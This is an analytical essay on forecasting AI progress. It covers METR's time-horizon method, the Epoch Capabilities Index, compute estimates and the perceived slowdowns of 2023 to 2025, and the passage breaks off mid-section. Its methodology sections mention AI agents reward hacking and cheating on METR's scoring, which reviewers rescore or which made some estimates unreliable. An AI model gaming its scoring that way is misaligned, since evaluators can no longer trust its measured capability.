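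Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post on AI forecasting, explains the history as three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and then ramjets. Each improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. On this account, ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, close to the 1976 speed record, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

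The second half of that explanation is more convincing than the first. The record-setting aircraft, an SR-71 spy plane, normally flew at about three times the speed of sound. Its pilot recalled in Air & Space Magazine's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* that the crew flew at that speed all the time and that the record wasn't difficult. A record set at an aircraft's ordinary cruising speed doesn't show where the physical limit is, but it does suggest that governments had stopped looking for it.

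One year without a new speed record for crewed aircraft would have been almost no evidence of a lasting slowdown, since the record changes only when somebody sets out to break it. In 1966 an observer would have learned more from asking whether any air force was paying for a faster crewed aircraft.

### How a trend can outlast the method behind it

When one method levels off along an S-curve, a broader measure of performance can keep growing if another method takes over. Suppose each method has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every ten years. The best available performance then grows tenfold each decade, doubling about every three years.

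Growth that depends on a succession of methods slows as each method nears its ceiling and speeds up once the next one overtakes it, so a long exponential of this kind contains a slow stretch in every decade. On a chart, the pause before a successor arrives looks like the beginning of the final plateau. Growth resumes only if a better method exists and someone will pay to develop it, and the charted data don't show whether either condition holds.

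Growth in the land speed record slowed, then recovered when a new kind of vehicle took over. Cars powered through their wheels held the record for decades, but by the end of that period they were raising it by just 1.8 mph a year, according to AI Impacts (2019). Jet-propelled vehicles then increased the rate to 164 mph a year. Someone plotting only wheel-driven cars in the early 1960s would have seen a near-plateau just before the overall record began its steepest climb. Wheel-driven cars continued to improve slowly, and the fastest reached 463 mph in 2018. The overall record has also plateaued, and has stood at 763 mph since 1997.

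The trend in storage also depends on which technology one plots. While disk density was growing at 14% a year, Fontana and colleagues found growth of 33% for flash memory and 25% for tape, with no sign of slowing in either. The slowdown in disks therefore didn't show that storage as a whole was slowing. But flash can replace disks only where its price allows, so someone planning a large archive on disks still had to take the disk slowdown seriously.

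Between 2004 and 2008, the price of solar power rose while shipments accelerated, so whether a forecaster saw progress reverse or speed up depended on which one they plotted. Both graphs would have been correct, but a government estimating the cost of its subsidies needed the price graph, while a factory owner planning capacity needed the one for shipments.

### Expecting a plateau too early

Official projections of solar deployment erred in the opposite direction from the disk roadmap. An Astral Codex Ten post reproduces a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares successive projections in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* with the actual figures. The agency repeatedly expected yearly additions of solar power to level off or even shrink, but they kept growing. The post makes the same complaint about the United Nations, which for years projected that falling birth rates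 in various countries would flatten out before they did.

This account is second-hand and doesn't give the size of the errors, but US records show how easily such a mistake could arise. According to EIA, total shipments of solar cells and modules grew a hundredfold from 1989 to 2009 and fell only in 2003, by 2%. The next year they rose by 66%. Anyone who took 2003 as the top of an S-curve would have missed a more than elevenfold increase over the following six years.

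Solar deployment must level off at some point, and Astral Codex Ten accepts that this is true of exponentials in general. The projections failed because they repeatedly predicted that it would level off soon. A forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, but one correct forecast is of little use after many wrong ones.

### Why these cases give no base rate

The fraction of these five slowdowns that ended is a poor estimate of the probability that an AI slowdown would end, because the five aren't a random sample of technologies that had a slow year. People remember them because they led to a dramatic recovery or a famous halt. The fraction also depends on how recovery is defined. Sequencing recovered if the test is another large fall in cost, but not if growth had to return to its old rate. AI Impacts' wider investigation doesn't provide a better count, since it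 looks for sudden leaps ahead of a trend rather than slowdowns.

The long price record for solar modules shows how often a bad year was a false alarm. EIA's two tables together cover 33 yearly changes in module prices, from 1989 to 2022. The price rose in 11 of them, yet modules ended up about thirteen times cheaper. Rises were somewhat more frequent than the one year in four implied by Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar, though the silicon shortage alone accounts for three of them. In a series this noisy, a year of rising prices was close to routine. A yearly decline in hard-disk density would have meant much more, because density was still growing by 14% a year in its worst documented stretch.

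## How are trendlines fitted to AI data?

AI capability has no natural unit, so forecasters have to construct one before they can fit a trendline. The choices they make in doing so can change the slope as much as a slow year would.

### From task times to a time horizon

To build its time-horizon series, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

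METR then gives the tasks to an AI agent, a model plus software called a "scaffold" that lets the model use tools. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs that involve reward hacking, where the agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length:

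*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))*

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers fix β at about 0.4, and the rest of the curve follows:

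| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 69% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

This curve is shallow, so a modest change in how many tasks a model passes can change its horizon a lot. If success on five-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60% and the curve kept its shape, the horizon would double.

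A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line by regression. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

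Fitting an exponential trend, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, is a choice. In its original paper, METR compared an exponential with a linear trend and with a hyperbolic one, which speeds up without limit, and the exponential fitted much better. METR rejected a logistic trend over time because it had seen no slowing and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. That comparison ended in March 2025. When METR refitted the whole record in January 2026, using a new set of tasks for the later models, the exponential fitted slightly less well than before.

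### One scale for many benchmarks

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from the "Rosetta Stone" paper by Ho and colleagues. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. If enough students sat both exams, examiners can use their marks to work out which was harder, and then compare students who sat only one or the other.

For AI, models take the place of students and benchmarks the place of exams:

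*score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))*

σ is the same logistic function as in METR's curve. C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then searched for the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

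Many solutions fit equally well, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI rescales these units for its public index.

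A regression on the frontier models then gives a slope of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), the figure used in the earlier compute calculation. The first stage uses no release dates or compute data, so it does not force capability to rise linearly over time. The roughly linear trend is therefore more informative than if the method had assumed it.

Ho and colleagues also checked the scale against METR's data, and capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. Their conversion is

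*time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)*

which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. A gain of 0.55 units a year then multiplies the horizon by 7.6, a doubling time of about four months. The ends of the interval give five months and a little under three and a half.

The weakest assumption is that a single number can describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on an image-based one. The same problem affects current frontier models. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. At 14 points a year, Astra is about seven weeks ahead on the overall index and eleven weeks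 behind on software.

### Counting training compute

Forecasters often estimate training compute by counting arithmetic operations. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

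The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed the developer achieved, and the training time. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Developers of leading models now often withhold these inputs, so outsiders have to infer them. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, a factor-of-two error in a model's compute equals a little over five months of growth. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the slope wouldn't change. But the most recent estimates, which are needed to detect a slow year, tend to be the least certain.

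The first method also misses some compute because it counts the tokens in the original training text but leaves out later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A developer who shifted compute from the original training to reinforcement learning could appear to have slowed down even if its total compute had not fallen.

### The start date changes the forecast

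In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. METR fitted a trendline from three different starting points. The last column below extends each one from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks and came out in November 2025, to a work-month of 167 hours:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | 167-hour horizon |
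|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

Going from 320 minutes to 167 hours takalmost exactly five doublings. Those doublings take about 32 months on a trendline fitted to the longest record and about 14 months on one fitted to the shortest. Forecasters can agree on every measurement and still get forecasts 17 months apart, because the forecasts differ only in how much of the past they include.

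The start date also determines what counts as a slow year. If the horizon grows sevenfold next year, that would be fast compared with the trend since 2019, ordinary compared with the trend since 2023, and very slow compared with the trend since 2024. Two forecasters who use different start dates could therefore move their forecasts in opposite directions in response to the same result.

A late start has something going for it, since the recent pace may better reflect how developers now train models. But a short record depends heavily on its last few points. The table below joins just two models at a time, and shows the doubling time in days if Opus 4.5 is at the bottom, middle or top of METR's 95% interval:

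| Compared with | Opus 4.5 at 170 minutes | At 320 minutes | At 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 182 | 113 | 76 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 176 | 151 | 128 |

Over nine months, uncertainty about this one model is enough to turn a pace close to the 2019–2025 average into one faster than METR's steepest trendline. Over 32 months, it matters much less. METR's regressions are steadier than this two-model comparison because they use more models. Some errors also affect both models in the comparison and cancel out.

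ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated in August 2025 that the horizon had doubled every 185 days or so in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. Five months later, METR's fit to models since 2024 gave 109 days on the old tasks, faster than either. The methods may well have differed, but that is a large disagreement about so short a period.

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so it contains neither the 196.5-day figure nor the 88.6-day one. METR calculates the interval by resampling tasks and runs, so it doesn't account for the chance that developers just had a good couple of years. The interval therefore can't establish that the growth rate has changed, which would need a separate statistical test.

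The Epoch index has a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures have different start dates and use different versions of the index, so acceleration alone can't explain the gap.

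### Tasks, models and thresholds

When METR changed the tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as about 20% faster progress, though strictly the doubling time is 21% shorter and the growth rate 26% higher. The models were mostly the same, but the new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the early points and raising the late ones. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

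METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it added them without a rigid selection rule. The since-2019 figure barely changed, but the new tasks could affect it less because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which had a smaller effect. With the tasks unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164, while o3 went from 94 to 78. Some of the change is random variation between runs, although o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with the old software.

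A forecaster must also decide which models to include in the trend. METR fits its trend to the frontier series, and 11 of the 14 re-estimated models set a record. Many prominent models don't set one. In a forum comment in *tdko's Shortform*, tdko noted that METR had measured the time horizon of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at only 39 minutes, when o3's was about 90 and Claude Opus 4's was about 80.

Including models that trail the best ones lowers the trendline, but it changes the slope only if those models become more or less common, or fall further behind, over time. A wave of small, cheap models in one year could therefore make average progress look slow while the best models kept improving at their previous rate.

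Fitting the trendline only to record-setting models avoids this but introduces a different bias. A model enters the frontier series when its measured score beats every earlier score, so an overestimated model is more likely to get in than an underestimated one. Because the series can't fall, several real improvements might fail to set a record after an overestimate, and the chart would show a false pause in progress.

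The success threshold affects a trendline's level far more than its slope. METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80%, even though Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. The threshold can still change how a single release looks. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but, as The Decoder pointed out, roughly matched older models at 80%, so someone following the 80% series could have called the release a stall.

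### Where measurement runs out

Percentage scores become less informative near the top. For a benchmark with a slope of 2 on Ho and colleagues' scale, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.02 units of capability, or about two weeks of frontier progress. Going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.35 units, or more than seven months. One mislabelled question in a hundred, trivial in the middle of the scale, could therefore hide most of a year's progress near the top.

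New benchmarks are also uninformative, because almost every model fails them. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks somewhat for this reason. Combining benchmarks helps, since a model that gets nearly everything right on one test may score in the middle of the range on another. This works only as long as people keep writing harder tests.

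METR's tasks have the same ceiling. To locate a 50% crossing, METR needs tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, up from 14. The extra tasks cut the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, and the rest are estimates.

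By February 2026, the ceiling was affecting estimates for the newest models. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress on METR's steepest trendline and two years on its longest.

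Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the since-2024 trendline predicts a horizon of about 9 hours for early February, and the since-2019 trendline predicts about 7. Both predictions fall well inside the estimate's interval, so the estimate couldn't settle which trendline was right. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact, which was the right conclusion on this evidence.

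In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once the best models reach that limit, a flat stretch on the chart is very weak evidence that progress has slowed. A further jump would be equally hard to confirm, and the 167-hour horizon in the forecasts above is about ten times the limit.

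Errors in the analysis can also affect a trendline. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. METR put the effect on recent models at up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which delays a forecast by one month at the fastest pace above and two at the slowest. The effect is much smaller than that of the choice of start date, but it falls mainly on the newest points, so it can flatten the end of the line.

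Cheating is harder to correct, because there is no obviously right way to score it. METR said its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, because they depended on whether it counted runs in which the model had cheated as failures, counted them as successes or left them out. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, a ten-point difference in the success rate near the middle would change the estimate by a factor of two.

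Errors in the human times affect the slope less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks that no human completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

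If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the line up without changing its slope, so the line reaches any given horizon earlier. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts that date by about three and a half months at the fastest pace in METR's table and nearly eight at the slowest.

An error that grows with task length would change the trendline's slope. Suppose METR's times are right for tasks of a few minutes but twice as long as they should be for tasks of several hours. Opus 4.5's true horizon would then be 160 minutes, and the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would be 179 days instead of 151. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks seem too short and progress too slow. This couldn't be tested with the available data. Few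 of the longest tasks have measured times, so neither error is easy to rule out.

### Do the tasks represent real work?

Some critics object to what METR measures. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because its tasks are contrived and its human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Witkin credits METR with being open about the first problem in its original paper, which acknowledged that software scores every task automatically, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes.

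METR accepts much of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

METR replies to criticism of its human sample that its contractors are skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. It adds that they lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project, so its times probably overstate how long such a person would take. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about skill, but it doesn't resolve the problem of sample size, which is a real weakness among the longest tasks.

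Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. METR replies that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all very short, and would be far more sensitive to broken ones. It has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Marcus is right that an 80% threshold leaves more room below the ceiling, which is a good reason to watch the 80% series now that the 50% one has reached its limit.

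Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models. METR's chart can't separate the two effects because METR tests each model together with its scaffold.

Forecasters need to know whether the gap between test tasks and real work stays constant. If the real tasks models can complete are always a tenth as long as the METR tasks they can complete, the doubling time is still right and only the dates need adjusting. If developers increasingly train models on work that software can score, the gap will widen and the trendline will overstate progress on other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses companies' data about their own internal work to argue that the gap is widening.

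### METR's November 2026 update

METR addressed both the ceiling and the realism of its tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

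In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people.

Those results show improvement, but not yet how fast it is happening. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are ranks, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

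Newsroom America also says that METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months, but the actual figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later figure for models since 2023, so a news summary can present a trend from one start date as if it covered the whole record.

The longer tasks should make the newest models' horizons easier to estimate, but they also change what the series measures. In January, new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by more than a month, even though the models were mostly the same. A forecaster who adds horizons from the November tasks to a line fitted on the January tasks could mistake the change of tasks for a fast or slow year. Comparing old and new models on the same tasks avoids that mistake.

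## When has AI progress looked slow, and how did forecasters respond?

AI progress has looked slow twice since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For about a year afterward, the best scores barely moved. Then, from late 2024 to late 2025, journalists and some researchers talked about AI hitting a "wall" while the same scores rose quickly.

### The year after GPT-4

In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The next model to beat it was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, which scores 126.5. An earlier edition of the index, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives the two models 125.8 and 126.6. The best score rose by less than a point in almost a year. From GPT-4 to early 2025, comparable models gained 6 points a year.

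Neither score is very precise. In the newer data, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be from about −5 to +6 points, and the top of that range just matches a normal year's gain. Models that take the same tests share some of their errors, so the real range is probably narrower.

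Release timing matters more, since most of the difference between a good year and a flat one comes from whether the window includes a single release. In the earlier edition, the best score rose by 8.0 points between 1 March 2023 and 29 February 2024, because the best model on the first date was still GPT-3.5, at 118.6. Moving the window two weeks later cuts the gain to 0.8 points. GPT-3.5's score is uncertain, and Epoch AI advises caution with anything before 2023, but no plausible correction would make the two gains equal.

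GPT-4 was also unusually good for its date. It scored about 3 points above the line that Epoch AI later fitted to models of its kind, while Claude 3 Opus scored nearly 3 points below it. A frontier series stays flat after an exceptional model until another model catches up.

Other developers were catching up quickly. The top score among models with openly available weights rose from 109.7 in February 2023 (Meta's LLaMA-65B) to 118.0 in December (Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B). Anthropic's score rose from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus less than eight months later. A chart that plots only record-setting models leaves out all of these except Claude 3 Opus.

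GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, the longest lead of any model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took the lead, and the median lead lasts about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Because new records are so frequent, a year's gain now depends much less on the exact start date. A flat year now would therefore be stronger evidence of a slowdown than the one in 2023.

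METR's time horizons make the lull look more real. On its newer tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6. Claude 3 Opus has no estimate on those tasks, but it does on the older ones. The last column below starts from GPT-4 and doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run average:

| Model | Release | Horizon on older tasks (minutes) | Doubling every 196 days from GPT-4 (minutes) |
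|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 (update) | November 2023 | 8.6 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 | 28 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 52 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 119 |

By February 2024, the best horizon was less than half of what the trend implied. Even the top of METR's interval for Claude 3 Opus, 12.9 minutes, is well below the trend's 19 minutes. Error in GPT-4's estimate could explain some of the shortfall, since a lower starting point would lower every figure in the last column. Still, growth was below the long-run pace on both sets of tasks, so progress at the frontier probably did slow briefly, and the choice of dates exaggerated the slowdown.

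The table also shows that the time horizon returned to the trendline in about two years, so the slowdown was the kind of bump that recovers fully. GPT-5 is only slightly above the line, however, so METR's March 2026 correction matters. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered estimates for recent models more than for earlier ones. A full 20% cut would put GPT-5 at 110 minutes, slightly below the line.

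A forecaster in early 2024 who extended the past year's flat trend would have expected the best Epoch score to be about 127 in August 2025. A forecaster who instead used 8.3 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate before April 2024, would have expected about 139. The actual score was 150. Ignoring the flat year would have cut the error from about 23 points to about 11, but the forecast would still have been too low because growth had nearly doubled.

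Epoch AI dates that acceleration to April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024 that contains almost the whole flat year. A line with one bend fits the data better than a straight one, and did so in about 80% or 90% of Epoch AI's resamples, depending on the criterion. The flat year and the acceleration aren't independent findings, because a lull just before a run of strong releases pushes the best-fitting bend towards the end of the lull and makes it sharper.

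No forecaster could have reacted to either chart at the time, because METR and Epoch AI built their measures later. People in early 2024 had individual test scores, announcements and their own experience of the models.

### The wall in the headlines

In November 2024, news reports described disappointing results from the next generation of models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The scaling laws described earlier apply to this stage.

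A month later, Willison (2024) recommended *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in a post of the same name. He wrote that developers had seemed able to keep improving models by adding data, parameters and training time, but that nobody had produced a convincing leap in the roughly two years since GPT-4. Interest had moved to "inference scaling", which means using more compute when a model answers a question, for example by letting it work through the problem first.

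Narayanan and his co-authors expected inference scaling to help with tasks that have clearly right or wrong answers, such as coding and mathematics. They doubted it would help much with writing, or with translation into a language whose idioms the model had never learned. They also argued that people should probably give less weight to industry insiders, who have a commercial interest in what they say about progress. That advice applies to both optimistic and pessimistic insiders.

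The doubts were about pre-training, but headlines made them sound like doubts about AI progress in general. Two days before Willison's post of 19 December, OpenAI had released the full version of o1, which scores 142.7 on the Epoch index, 16 points above GPT-4. Most of that gain came from methods other than a larger pre-training run, so the score was consistent with the doubts about pre-training but did not support the idea of a general slowdown.

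GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a more direct test, because OpenAI had scaled up pre-training to make it. It scores 137.6, which is 5 points below o1, a model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, and their intervals don't overlap. But GPT-4.5 was 2 points above Epoch AI's trendline for models that don't reason at length before answering, which gives 135.6 for the day of its release.

GPT-4.5 therefore doesn't show that progress from ordinary models had slowed over time. Returns from scaling may still have fallen, but outsiders can't tell from the score because OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the model took. A score slightly above the trendline would be disappointing if the model had taken far more compute than the trend required. The claim that returns had weakened rests mostly on what people inside the companies told reporters.

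### GPT-5 arrives on the trendline

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to a poor reception. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore recalls that its benchmark gains over its predecessor were marginal, that many fans found it worse to talk to, and that the launch revived talk of AI progress hitting a wall.

The first complaint was accurate, since GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the Epoch index, only 2.5 points above o3-pro. But o3-pro had come out just two months earlier, so the gain works out to about 16 points a year. The trendline that Epoch AI later fitted gives 150.1 for GPT-5's release date, so the model that people took as evidence of a stall was almost exactly on trend.

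GPT-5 scored 14.2 points higher than o1-preview, which was released eleven months earlier, in September 2024. It scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model a year before GPT-5's release. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the 20-point gain is meaningful only in comparison with other gains. The preceding gain, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was less than 4 points over 15 months.

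GPT-5's name probably contributed to the disappointment. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about 7 points in one release, and people may have expected a similar improvement from the next whole-number version. But OpenAI had spread the improvement over o1, o3 and several other releases. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5, as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence that November, according to Landymore. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1, about a point below the trendline for its date. That gap is well within the error of these estimates, so Gemini 3 wasn't meaningfully behind the trend, but it gave no more reason for optimism than GPT-5 had.

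Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told The Guardian that there was a "clear possibility" of hitting a wall. He also called a stall unlikely and expected progress to continue. The two statements are compatible, but Landymore's headline included only the first.

### Why weaker pre-training didn't stop the index

By a rough calculation, little of GPT-5's advance over GPT-4 came from larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly three times as many. At Ho and colleagues' average return from compute, 0.168, a threefold increase adds 0.19 units on their scale. One of their units is worth about 23 points on the public index, so the extra compute accounts for a little over 4 of the 24 points between the two models.

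Both compute estimates are rough. The top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly ten times GPT-4's compute, but even that would account for only about 9 points. The rest must have come from something else, so returns from pre-training could have been disappointing without reducing the total much.

Much of the rest came with reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers give these models extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models work through problems at length in writing before they respond. By Epoch AI's figures, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. On the day o1-preview came out, the trendline for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the trendline for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

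Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this pattern by fitting eight types of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. The researchers caution that developers changed several things within a few months, including training methods and the compute spent on each answer, so the split can't show which change mattered most.

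The fourth measure was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its data best, showing no acceleration. This is weak evidence, because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models. But the three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, the areas where Narayanan and his co-authors had expected inference scaling to help.

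Someone who used AI mainly for writing could therefore have been right to see 2025 as a slow year. The index can't settle that disagreement because it contains few tests of writing.

### Timelines move out, then back

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, changed a lot during these episodes. Wiblin (2026) traced the changes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

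The first reasoning models led people to expect faster progress. In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company now knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, depicted AI fully automating its own research in 2027.

In the second half of the year, forecasts moved the other way. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for strong AGI went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026. Although a year had passed, the expected wait had grown from six and a half years to nearly eight. If forecasters hadn't changed their estimate of the total progress needed, and 2025 had gone as they expected, they must have cut the pace they expected afterwards by about 30%.

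The record of 2025 doesn't show a slowdown of that kind:

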